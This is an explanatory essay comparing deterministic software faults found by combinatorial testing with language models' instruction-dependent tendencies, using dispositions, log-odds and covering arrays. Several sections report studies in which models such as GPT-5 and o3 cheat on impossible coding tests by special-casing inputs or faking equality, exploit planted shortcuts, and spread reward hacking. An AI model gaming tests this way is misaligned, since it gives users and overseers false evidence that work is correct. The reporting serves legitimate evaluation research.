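# Software faults that fire on exact settings versus language model tendencies that shift with instructions

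## What are the two kinds of failure being compared?

Combinatorial testing looks for software defects by running a program under many combinations of its settings. It assumes that a mistake in the code causes a failure whenever a few particular settings coincide. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also have settings, because the companies that deploy them configure them with written instructions. But an unwanted behavior in a language model usually has some probability of appearing, which the instructions raise or lower. How much of the assumption behind combinatorial testing applies to language models depends on exactly how these two kinds of failure differ.

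### A microwave oven and a coding assistant

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied how many conditions it takes to make a program fail. In their example, the control module of a microwave oven fails when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes. Each setting is one parameter fixed at one value, and the pair is a triggering combination, meaning a set of settings that together make the program fail. The combination is minimal because changing either setting prevents the failure. Its interaction number, the count of settings in a minimal triggering combination, is two. (Kuhn and colleagues call this the failure-triggering fault interaction number, or FTFI number.) Testing every pair of settings once would reveal the problem, provided the program meets certain assumptions, including that it does the same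 thing each time.

The coding assistant example is more recent. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave language models programming tasks, each with a description in English and a set of tests, which are short checks that run the finished code and compare its output with an expected value. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the descriptions, so no honest solution could pass. In their simplest illustration, the description asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires the function to reject 7. A correct function fails that test, but adding a line that returns "false" for 7 makes it pass. Zhong and colleagues count every such pass as cheating.

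On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when told to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Both instructions forbade changing the tests. There is no obvious equivalent here to the exact settings of High power and 20 minutes, since GPT-5 didn't cheat on some tasks under the first instruction and still cheated on a few under the second.

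A single incident can also involve both kinds of failure. The assistant has some probability of writing the extra line about the number 7. Once that line is in the program, it is an ordinary software defect, and the function will give the wrong answer for 7 every time.

### From fault to failure

People use the word "bug" for faults, errors and failures, which engineers distinguish. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, supplies the usual terms. A fault causes an error, and an error may cause a failure. The paper's definition of "fault" includes broken hardware and hostile attacks, but a narrower one is enough for software testing. In this sense, a fault is a static defect in a program, such as a wrong line of code, that exists whether or not the code ever runs. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal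 state. A failure is observed behavior that departs from what the system is required to do.

The oven can illustrate a fault, an error and a failure. Suppose it has low, medium and high power levels, stored as 30, 50 and 100, and cooking times of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. The code calculates the total heating by multiplying the power by the time in seconds, and stores the result in a memory cell that cannot hold a number above 65,535. The undersized cell is the fault. Medium power for 20 minutes and high power for 10 minutes both give 60,000, which fits. High power for 20 minutes gives 120,000, so the stored value wraps around past zero to 54,464. That wrong number is the error. The oven then switches off after about nine minutes instead of 20, which is the failure.

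Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it produces an error and dormant until then. They call the input that triggers the error the activation pattern, which here is the two button presses. An error does not always cause a failure. If a cook opens the door after five minutes and cancels the program, the oven never uses the wrong number and the cook never finds out about it. Redundancy can also prevent a failure. For example, a second timer that checked the first might correct the mistake before it affected the food.

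The oven is an unusually simple example. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, whose activation testers can reproduce, from elusive faults, whose activation they cannot reproduce systematically. They judge that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, because activation depends on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests. Such a fault can look random to someone who cannot see the internal state. Ordinary software therefore also fails occasionally, so occasional failure alone does not set language models apart.

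### How written instructions configure a model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Two runs from identical text may therefore differ at one token, and if one begins a line of code with "if" and the other with "return", they will go on to write different programs.

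*Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) describes a model's output as the statistically most probable continuation of its input. Strictly, that holds only when the software always picks the top-ranked token, and even then it applies to each token in turn, not necessarily to the whole output. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks a less probable token, so a behavior can appear occasionally without ever being the most likely one.

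How often that happens depends partly on a control called temperature. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for customers who run Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, defines temperature as the amount of randomness in the response, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 as the default. The software raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the software squares both numbers, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, or about 98.8% against 1.2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time. A related control, top-p, discards the least probable tokens before the software picks one.

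Testers can no longer try to make some models behave like the oven by adjusting these controls. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that includes temperature or top-p still succeeds, but those settings have no effect.

There are two ways to change how a model behaves. Training alters the model's weights, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities. Instructing adds text to the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The most important such text is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A shop might use one to tell its assistant to discuss only the shop's products, answer briefly, and pass complaints on to a human. Each instruction can be present or absent, so each is a parameter with at least two values, and "absent" counts as a setting just as "High" does.

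A system prompt is more like the buttons on the oven than the code inside, because every customer of a model uses the same weights, whatever their instructions. But the oven's buttons supply two numbers to a calculation that someone wrote down and that anyone with the source code can follow. The model's instructions become part of a text, and the whole text affects the probability of every token that comes after it.

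### Capability and propensity

Skill has little to do with why the assistant cheats under one wording and seldom under another. Any model that can write a prime-number function can also write a line that makes an exception for 7. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For testing, it helps to define propensity a little more strictly, as a probability that depends on the context. GPT-5 then has one propensity to cheat under the loose wording and another under the strict wording.

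*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between capability and propensity with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system is good at finding the most productive assignment, but it has a bias about gender or age. When those characteristics are involved, it makes unfair or inefficient choices that it would not otherwise make, and more skill at scheduling would not fix this. Zhong and colleagues measured the same separation in the cheating experiment. Their different wordings greatly changed the models' propensity to cheat but made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable tasks.

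In the standard models of test performance, more of a capability never hurts, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with risk aversion, using a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth $15 on average and the long shot only $5, so someone too timid would choose wrongly by taking the $10, and someone too reckless by taking the long shot. In their experiments, they used prompts to push models toward one extreme or the other. Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 propensities, from altruism to the need for power. They recommend using system prompts to shift a model along a seven-step scale, and so assume that instructions change tendencies by degrees.

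Testers observe a failure rate, the share of runs that fail, rather than the propensity itself. That rate can come from running one input many times or from running many different inputs. GPT-5's cheating rates are of the second kind because they cover a whole set of programming tasks. Philosophers found the same ambiguity when discussing the fragility of crockery.

### Dispositions, sure-fire and graded

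A disposition is a property that concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. The standard example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the fragility of a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. Philosophers call the striking the stimulus and the shattering the manifestation.

A dormant fault is a disposition in this sense. The oven has it before anyone plugs it in. The stimulus is the pair of settings, and the manifestation is the early stop. The simplest account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple conditional analysis, fits the oven exactly: a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

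The account fits the glass less well. A glass wrapped in packing material survives being struck. Most people would say that it is still fragile and that the packing only stops it from breaking, or "masks" the disposition. Some philosophers reply that the glass was only ever disposed to break when struck without packing, so the full list of conditions has to mention the packing. Software testers do much the same when they add another setting to a triggering combination.

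Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, raised further problems. One glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false, so it can't express a difference in degree. They also imagined a very sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. As Vetter retells the case in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, the block withstands heavy blows, but if it lands on one particular corner, at just the right angle and with exactly the right force, a chain reaction breaks it. Nobody would call the block fragile, even though it is certain to break in that one circumstance. Corner, angle and force make a triggering combination with an interaction number of three, and combinatorial testing searches for combinations of this kind.

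Manley and Wasserman proposed counting cases as a remedy. An object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the ways it could be dropped, and it is more fragile than another if that proportion is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and nobody has said how to weigh them. Failure rates across many inputs have the same weakness. The figure in "cheats on 85% of tasks" depends on which tasks were included.

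Vetter found a subtler problem, which involves two fragile objects. One always breaks in 99 out of every 100 ways of being dropped and never breaks in the remaining way. The other has a 99% chance of breaking however it is dropped. A long series of varied drops would show about the same breakage for each, but only the first has safe drops that a careful experimenter could find. A failure rate across many tasks can hide the same difference. A model that always cheats on certain tasks and never on the rest can have the same overall rate as one that might cheat on any of them, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them.

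Masks also come in degrees. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that bubble wrap can count as a mask without fully protecting a glass. Lowering the chance of breakage from 100% to 10%, or from 10% to 1%, is enough. The strict wording had a similar effect on GPT-5. The weights were the same and the assistant could still write the exception for 7, but the added text made it far less likely to do so.

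Turyn also warns against confusing a mask with luck. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. One clean run under a new instruction is therefore no evidence that the instruction works. The right test compares a set of cases with the suspected mask to a set without it.

It also matters which object has the disposition. A glass is fragile, but a parcel of glass and bubble wrap is not. Similarly, a bare model may have a strong propensity to cheat while the configured assistant, which combines the model with a system prompt, has a weak one. A company that tests only the configured assistant learns little about what will happen when a customer replaces the system prompt with their own instructions.

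The oven and the assistant both have dispositions to fail, but these differ in two ways. First, the oven's disposition is sure-fire, meaning it stops early whenever the condition holds, while the assistant's is graded, meaning it cheats with a probability that depends on the condition. Second, they differ in what philosophers call the causal basis, the feature of a thing that produces the manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson in which the basis of a sure-fire disposition is enough, together with the stimulus, to bring about the manifestation, and the basis of a probabilistic one is enough to bring about the relevant chance of it. The oven's basis is an undersized memory cell, which a programmer can find, read and enlarge. The assistant's basis is something in the weights, and an engineer can print out every weight and still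 not know which of them matter.

Whether a failure is sure-fire or graded is separate from whether its basis is known. A coin toss is graded for well-understood reasons, while a program that crashes on every launch can be sure-fire even though nobody has worked out why. A language model that cheats some of the time combines graded failure with an unknown basis, which makes it awkward to test and repair.

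### Log-odds

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing influences on a graded disposition. Suppose one layer of wrapping takes a glass from a 10% chance of breaking to 1%, and another takes a different glass from 50% to 8%. The first removes 9 percentage points and the second removes 42, but they are about equally strong in the sense that each divides the odds of breaking by about 11.

The log-odds scale shows this. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 1% has about −4.6. Going from 10% to 1% is therefore a shift of about −2.4, and the same shift from 50% gives about 8%. Separate influences on a probability often add up on this scale when they do not add up in percentages, though whether they do in a given case has to be measured.

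The logistic function, 1/(1+e^(−*x*)), converts log-odds *x* back to a probability. It is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use it in their models of both capabilities and propensities. The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so no finite influence on the log-odds can bring a graded disposition to certainty. Their capability model also has a parameter for how steeply the curve rises around a threshold. As that parameter grows without limit, the curve becomes a step like the oven's, with a probability of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

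## What must a program be like for a combination of settings to trigger a fault?

Combinatorial testing depends on programs failing every time the triggering combination of settings occurs, as the microwave oven does. Researchers in the field have defined this property precisely enough to separate claims that are true by definition from those that could be false.

### The formal model

A program has *k* parameters, each with a finite list of values. A test fixes every parameter at one of its values, and the program either passes or fails it. A combination fixes only some of the parameters and leaves the others open. A test contains a combination if it includes all of the combination's settings, and a combination is triggering if every test that contains it fails. (Papers on testing usually call a set of *t* settings a "*t*-way interaction", whether or not it causes a failure.)

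Suppose the oven also has a clock that can show 12-hour or 24-hour time. High power with 20 minutes is a triggering combination, because the oven stops early in either clock format. High power alone is not, because the oven works properly on High for ten minutes. "High, 20 minutes, 24-hour clock" is also triggering, although the clock has nothing to do with the failure. Adding a setting to a triggering combination always gives another triggering combination, because every test that contains the longer combination also contains the shorter one and therefore fails.

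To exclude settings that don't help trigger the fault, testers look for minimal triggering combinations. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Nie and Leung, who proposed it in 2011 as the "minimal failure-causing schema". *A Framework for Automated Combinatorial Test Generation, Execution, and Fault Characterization* (Bonn, Fögen and Lichter, 2019) defines a triggering combination as minimal if dropping any one setting leaves a combination that appears in at least one passing test.

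Dropping settings one at a time is enough to check that a triggering combination is minimal here, because a combination that doesn't trigger the fault cannot start triggering it by losing more settings. This isn't true of the failing scenarios in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, which are made up of many changes. Removing one change might stop the failure, and removing two might bring it back. Proving that a scenario of *n* changes is minimal could take 2ⁿ−1 tests, so the paper's algorithm is designed only to find "1-minimal" scenarios, in which removing any single change makes the failure disappear.

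If a program always gives the same result for the same test, and every result is a pass or a fail, then the definitions guarantee that any failure has a minimal triggering combination. The full set of *k* settings in the failing test is triggering, because only that test contains all of them and it fails. Removing settings for as long as the rest remains triggering then leaves a minimal combination. Since the existence of triggers follows from the definitions, the discovery about software would be that they are short.

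### A backup program with four options

A hypothetical backup program has four options that can each be on or off: compression, encryption, a schedule and email notices. A mistake in the code makes compressed archives unreadable unless the program also encrypts them. The only minimal triggering combination is compression on with encryption off, and its interaction number is two.

Testing everything would take 16 tests. There are 24 possible pairs of settings, since the four options form six pairs and each pair has four versions. Every test contains six of them, and five well-chosen tests contain all 24:

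| Test | Compression | Encryption | Schedule | Notices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | pass |
| 2 | off | on | on | on | pass |
| 3 | on | off | on | on | fail |
| 4 | on | on | off | on | pass |
| 5 | on | on | on | off | pass |

This table is a covering array of strength two. Any two of its option columns contain all four combinations of values, so at least one test triggers any fault that needs only two settings. Here, test 3 triggers the fault.

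Any of the six pairs of settings in test 3 might cause the failure, but the passing tests rule out three of them. A triggering combination makes every test that contains it fail, so one passing test is enough to rule out a pair. Test 2 rules out the schedule with notices, test 4 rules out compression with notices, and test 5 rules out compression with the schedule. The passing tests also rule out all four single settings. The three remaining pairs combine encryption off with compression on, with the schedule on, and with notices on. A sixth test, with compression and encryption off and the other two options on, contains the last two of these pairs. It passes, which leaves only encryption off with compression on.

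This conclusion rests partly on the assumption that the trigger has at most two settings. Without it, the tester couldn't rule out the combination "compression on, schedule on, notices on", which also appears in test 3 and in no passing test. A passing test rules out every combination it contains, but a failing test only leaves them as possible triggers, so confirming the suspected pair directly would mean running all four tests that contain it. That is easy here, but with 20 on/off options, 262,144 tests contain any given pair.

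The list also grows quickly. With four options there are 80 possible combinations, from single settings to full tests. Ji and colleagues count 59,048 for ten options with two values each. (Each option is on, off or unmentioned, which gives 3¹⁰ possibilities, less the empty one.)

### What the deductions take for granted

A tester can reasonably rule out a pair of settings after one passing test only if the program would pass that test again. Methods for identifying triggering combinations generally assume that a given input always produces the same output. If the backup program occasionally wrote a good archive by luck, the tester could rule out the pair that triggers the fault and base later deductions on that mistake. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) accordingly lists nondeterministic environments among those that do not support adaptive testing, in which the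 tester chooses new tests based on earlier results, as with the sixth test above.

Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2024), in *Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors*, point out that if every combination appears in several tests, a covering array can still show whether a fault is present when a few results are missing or wrong. But this redundancy protects only against occasional errors, and even ordinary software sometimes fails too irregularly for it to help.

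Testers also need a way to know what the program should have done, called an oracle, to decide whether each result is a pass or a failure. Bonn and colleagues assume that an automatic oracle is available, but an oracle can be the most expensive part of testing. For example, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots when two aircraft come too close. According to Ji and colleagues, working out how it should behave involved building eleven data-collection sites across the United States and gathering hundreds of hours of radar data. When the result is a quantity, such as the speed of a network, Colbourn and Syrotiuk have testers choose a threshold and count anything worse as a failure.

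By definition, every test that contains a triggering combination fails, whatever its other settings. In real programs, though, another setting can prevent the failure. Suppose a registration form crashes if someone enters "123" as a family name. The form checks the title first, and if the title is also "123", it correctly rejects the entry and never reaches the family name. With three possible titles and three possible first names, nine tests contain the bad family name, and three of them pass because of the bad title. The bad family name alone is therefore not a triggering combination. The minimal triggering combinations are the bad family name with each of the two valid titles, so the interaction number is two, where a programmer would probably have said one. The model can represent any exception this way, but only with longer combinations. A tester who tries the bad family name just once,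 with the other entries chosen at random, has a one in three chance of missing the crash.

Testers have to assume that a fault's trigger involves only a few settings, because the method would be useless if triggers were long combinations. Many settings can still affect the program. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) write in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* that many factors may affect what the software does, but only a few are involved in a fault that makes it fail.

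Finally, testers want the triggering combination because it should lead a programmer to the mistake in the code. They assume that correcting the mistake will remove the failure from every test that contains the combination, unless another fault also causes it. In the NASA project that Kuhn and colleagues studied, several sites ran copies of the same system. Engineers corrected each fault at the site where it was found and sent the correction to the other sites with later releases, which makes sense if every copy contains the same mistake. One mistake can also have several triggering combinations. If the oven had a 15-minute button, High power for 15 minutes would give 90,000 and overflow the same memory cell, and a larger cell would prevent both failures.

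### Finding the culprit as well as the failure

The five-test array showed that the backup program had a fault but could not identify the pair that triggered it without a sixth test. Let ρ(*T*) be the set of tests in an array that contain combination *T*. A covering array guarantees only that ρ(*T*) is non-empty for every *T* of the chosen size. In the backup example, the three remaining pairs each appeared only in test 3, so they had the same ρ, and the results would have been the same whichever pair triggered the fault.

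Colbourn and McClary designed two stronger kinds of array to avoid this. In a locating array for a single fault, no two combinations have the same ρ, so each possible faulty combination produces a different pattern of failures. In a detecting array for a single fault, no combination's ρ lies entirely inside another's, so every harmless combination appears in at least one test that does not contain the faulty one. That test passes, so the tester can find the faulty combination by ruling out every combination that appears in a passing test. This elimination isn't guaranteed to work with a locating array, and Colbourn and Syrotiuk say that nobody knows an efficient way to analyze a locating array's results.

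Locating and detecting arrays give more information than covering arrays but need more tests. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) compare the three designs on a shopping app with three order totals, two kinds of address, three shipping methods and four ways to pay, which makes 72 possible orders. Their covering array for pairs has 13 tests, their locating array 19 and their detecting array 24. The last two can identify one faulty pair. A tester who uses a larger array runs the extra tests even if nothing fails, so many prefer to start with a covering array and add tests only after a failure.

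Both stronger designs also need a limit on the number of faults. Suppose the backup program had two faults, one triggered when compression and encryption were both on, and the other when compression was on and encryption was off. Every test with compression on would fail. The same tests would fail if the two faults instead involved compression with the schedule on and compression with the schedule off, so running all 16 tests would not distinguish the two cases. Colbourn, Fan and Horsley make the general point in *Fault Location and Resolvable Set Systems* (2015) that without a limit on the number of faulty combinations, even running every possible test may not locate them.

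Another approach is to rank the suspect combinations by probability. Ji and colleagues start from the engineers' knowledge and the assumption that shorter combinations are more likely to be causes, then update each suspect's probability as test results come in. A suspect might end up with a 70% probability of being a root cause, but that number describes the tester's knowledge, since the program itself would still fail every time or never.

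### How one failure hides another

A covering array guarantees that every pair of settings appears in some test, but the program may crash before using them. In the backup example, only test 3 combines encryption off with the schedule on. If the program crashed in that test while compressing the first file, it would never reach the scheduler. The tests would then miss a second fault in how the scheduler handles unencrypted backups, even though the array covers that pair.

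Researchers call this a masking effect, and *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* (2011) conjectures that it leaves many behaviors untested in practice. The paper proposes testing in rounds. After each round, testers look for signs of masking, estimate which settings caused it and adapt the next tests to work around them. Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues published a later version of this approach in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing* (2014).

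Two faults can together create a triggering combination that neither would create alone. Suppose the backup program fails when compression is on and encryption is off, and a separate mistake makes it fail when encryption and the schedule are both on. Any test with compression and the schedule both on will then fail, because of the first fault if encryption is off and the second if it is on. Compression with the schedule is therefore a triggering combination, and it is minimal because either setting can appear in a passing test without the other. Yet a programmer who looked for code connecting compression to the schedule would find nothing wrong with it. According to *Identifying Failure-Causing Schemas in the Presence of Multiple Faults*, most algorithms for finding minimal triggering combinations focus on programs with a single fault.

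### How many settings real failures need

The main evidence that triggers involve few conditions comes from studies of old bug reports. Kuhn and colleagues analyzed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large system for gathering and storing scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. For each report, they worked out how many conditions were needed to cause the failure. They then compared the results with earlier studies of other software.

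Wallace and Kuhn studied 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions to trigger it. Kuhn and Reilly did the same analysis on bug reports for early releases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. More than 70% of those failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Some of the failures counted as needing six may have needed fewer, because the reports did not always make clear whether a condition was necessary, and the researchers counted it when in doubt.

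Testing all pairs of settings worked less well on an experimental planning program that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. The tests found over 80% of the bugs that affected the program's ability to find a plan or the plan's correctness, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in finished products needed fewer conditions than failures in software still under development. They had expected the opposite, because testers should have caught the easy failures before release. They also mention two disasters that each needed only one condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost when its horizontal velocity, higher than that of earlier rockets, caused a number conversion to fail. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field led to a division by zero that brought down the network and disabled the ship.

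These figures may understate how many failures need more than two conditions. The medical study started with 342 recalls, but only 109 contained enough information to count the conditions, and 106 of those needed one or two. If all the other 233 had needed more, testing every pair would have caught only 31% of the total. That is surely too pessimistic, but the missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample, since a failure with a complicated cause is harder to explain in a report. All the studies have this problem to some extent. A failure that needed nine conditions would seldom occur, and if it did, the person reporting it might never work out all nine.

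Comparisons with exhaustive testing avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone noticing and explaining a failure in use. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, reports that in multiple studies, covering all combinations of four to six settings detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. But such studies are possible only for programs small enough to test exhaustively. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined 295,624 sets of tests across eight open-source projects and found that the share of combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. This supports covering combinations but does not establish that six is the maximum number of settings needed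 to trigger a fault.

### From short triggers to "effectively exhaustive" testing

If triggers are short, a small number of tests can replace an astronomical number. Suppose that no minimal triggering combination in a program has more than *t* settings, and that at least one possible test would fail. That test contains a minimal triggering combination. A covering array of strength *t* includes every combination of *t* or fewer settings, so one of its tests contains the same triggering combination and, by definition, fails. Therefore, if every test in the array passes, no possible test would fail.

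Testing every combination of four settings takes far fewer tests than trying every possible input. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ possible tests. There are 48,450,000 combinations of four settings, but each test contains 4,845 of them. If no combination were repeated, 10,000 tests would cover them all, but about 20,000 is a realistic figure. According to NIST, the number of tests generally grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of parameters, *v* the number of values for each, and *t* the number of settings in each combination. Extra parameters therefore add few tests, and NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 parameters, but raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly *v*.

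A real program shows the same pattern. In *On Use of Coverage Metrics in Assessing Effectiveness of Combinatorial Test Designs*, Czerwonka tested findstr, a Windows tool that searches files for text, using a description of its inputs that allows 405,000 combinations. The smallest test sets contained 125 tests to cover every pair of input values, 643 to cover every triple, 2,851 for every combination of four and 10,630 for every combination of five.

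The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that no minimal triggering combination has more than *t* settings. Running the array cannot confirm this, because a fault that needs *t*+1 settings might not be triggered by any of the tests, and they would all pass as they would for a program without faults. The tests can still trigger such a fault by chance. Ji and colleagues tested a TCAS program with 19 tests that covered all pairs of settings. The program had a known fault that needed three settings: particular values for two separation distances and for a switch that prevents climbing. Two of the 19 tests happened to contain all three and failed, but covering all pairs did not guarantee this.

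Czerwonka's results for findstr hint that more than three settings can matter. Of the 100 sets of tests that covered all triples, 24 exercised fewer branches of the program's code than the worst of the sets that covered only pairs. If each missing branch could have been reached by some triple alone, all 100 sets would have reached them. So some branches must have depended on at least four settings at once, or on something outside Czerwonka's list of inputs. A test has to run a branch to reveal a fault in it, though running the branch doesn't guarantee that the fault will appear.

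The list of inputs is a weak point in any such test. Most real inputs have far more than ten possible values, so testers divide the values into classes and try one from each, assuming the program treats all members of a class alike. In NIST's example of a two-setting fault, the program fails when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A tester who treated all volumes below 5 as one class, and tested only 3, could cover every pair and still miss the failure. Kuhn and colleagues call testing with such classes "pseudoexhaustive" for this reason. They add that the method may work less well for real-time software and other programs whose failures depend on the order of events.

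They also accept that nobody can know in advance how many settings it will take to trigger a new program's failures. They advise relying on the history of similar programs and adding a margin, so if failures in those programs have never needed more than four settings, testers should cover all combinations of five. They generally suggest covering combinations of four to six settings, depending on how reliable the software has to be. How well the premise holds therefore depends on how closely a new program resembles the old ones. Qin and colleagues note that testers have recently begun to use combinatorial testing on large language models, but Kuhn and colleagues counted failures only in conventional programs.

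## Do instructions make a language model fail, or only make failure more or less likely?

If language models failed the way the microwave oven does, some instruction, alone or combined with a few others, would make a model misbehave every time. Experiments that vary the instructions have mostly found that changing the wording changes the failure rate, sometimes from almost always to almost never and sometimes by only a few percentage points. But most of these experiments report a single rate across many different tasks, so they don't show whether a model would behave the same way if given the same task and instructions again.

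### Four versions of one request

ImpossibleBench, the experiment in which GPT-5 cheated to pass flawed tests, uses programming tasks from two existing collections, with 103 hard, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests in two ways. A "one-off" change replaces one correct answer with a wrong one, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. A "conflicting" change keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

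A special exception for the number 2 can't satisfy two conflicting tests. The program has to do something stranger, such as counting calls to the function and giving a different answer the second time. In one SWE-bench task, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text. Passing such tests takes some ingenuity, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. For SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded any altered tests that the original correct solution or the unchanged program could pass. They had no standard solutions for checking the altered LiveCodeBench tests this way.

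They tried four versions of the request on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade changing the tests.

| Version | What else it told the model |
|---|---|
| A (loosest) | Follow the specification and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Follow the specification, point out any flawed tests, and put correctness above passing them |
| D (strictest) | Follow the specification, stop and explain if a test is flawed, and don't shape the code to pass it |

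GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, both cheated on more than 85% of tasks under versions A and B. Under version D, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the 103 tasks (about one task) and o3 on 33% (about 34 tasks). Version B leaves out the demand to pass all the tests, so that demand wasn't needed to trigger the cheating. The models could see the tests, and they got feedback and another try after each failed attempt.

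GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, which cut the odds of cheating by a factor of more than 1,000. For o3, the factor was at least 11. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, nearly the same change of wording had far less effect. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of them under a loose prompt similar to B and 54% under a strict one adapted from D, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. The odds fell by factors of only about 1.7 and 1.2. So a tester can't measure the effect of the strict wording on one set of tasks and assume it will be the same on another. The SWE-bench tasks are longer and involve many files, and the models had tools for running commands and editing those files, which generally led to more cheating. It isn't clear which of these differences weakened the instruction.

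*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified more than half of the submitted solutions as exploiting a shortcut, and the prompt lowered that rate by only about six percentage points.

Changing what a model can do sometimes works better than changing its instructions. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, which looks for agents that covertly pursue their own goals. Scheming rates were near zero at baseline, and where the researchers did produce a high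 rate, removing a single tool lowered it sharply.

Text without instructions can also change how often a model fails. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on a problem with a record of earlier submissions. When the record was empty, 32% cheated. Among agents that had already seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, which is about five times the odds. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

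### Seven degrees of one instruction

The four versions of the ImpossibleBench request differ in content as well as strength, so they can't show whether behavior changes gradually as an instruction gets stronger. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this more directly. For each of four propensities, they wrote seven system prompts ranging from one extreme to the other. For risk, level +3 gives the model an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty, +2 a strong one, +1 a mild one and 0 none. The negative levels mirror these with a preference for risk. The other three propensities were preferring red to blue, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

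Twelve models answered about 350 multiple-choice questions for each propensity. The questions were easy, so a wrong answer would usually reflect the bias and not a lack of skill. To turn the answers into a measurement, the researchers needed a formula in which too much of a propensity hurts as well as too little. Suppose a system that likes red has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will. Each question therefore has a band of propensities within which a system tends to answer correctly, and the two-sided logistic model gives the probability of a correct answer as

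*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)).

Here θ is the system's propensity, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper ends of the band, and σ is the logistic function. The first σ falls toward 0 when the propensity is too low and the second when it is too high, so the curve looks like a hill. The slope *a* sets how steep its sides are. Without a correction, a narrow band would produce a low hill, wrongly implying that a question with little room for bias is hard even for an unbiased system. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this by replacing *a* with *a*′ = *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, where *r* is half the width of the band, and setting *A* to 1/σ(*a*′*r*)². The probability is then exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at each end.

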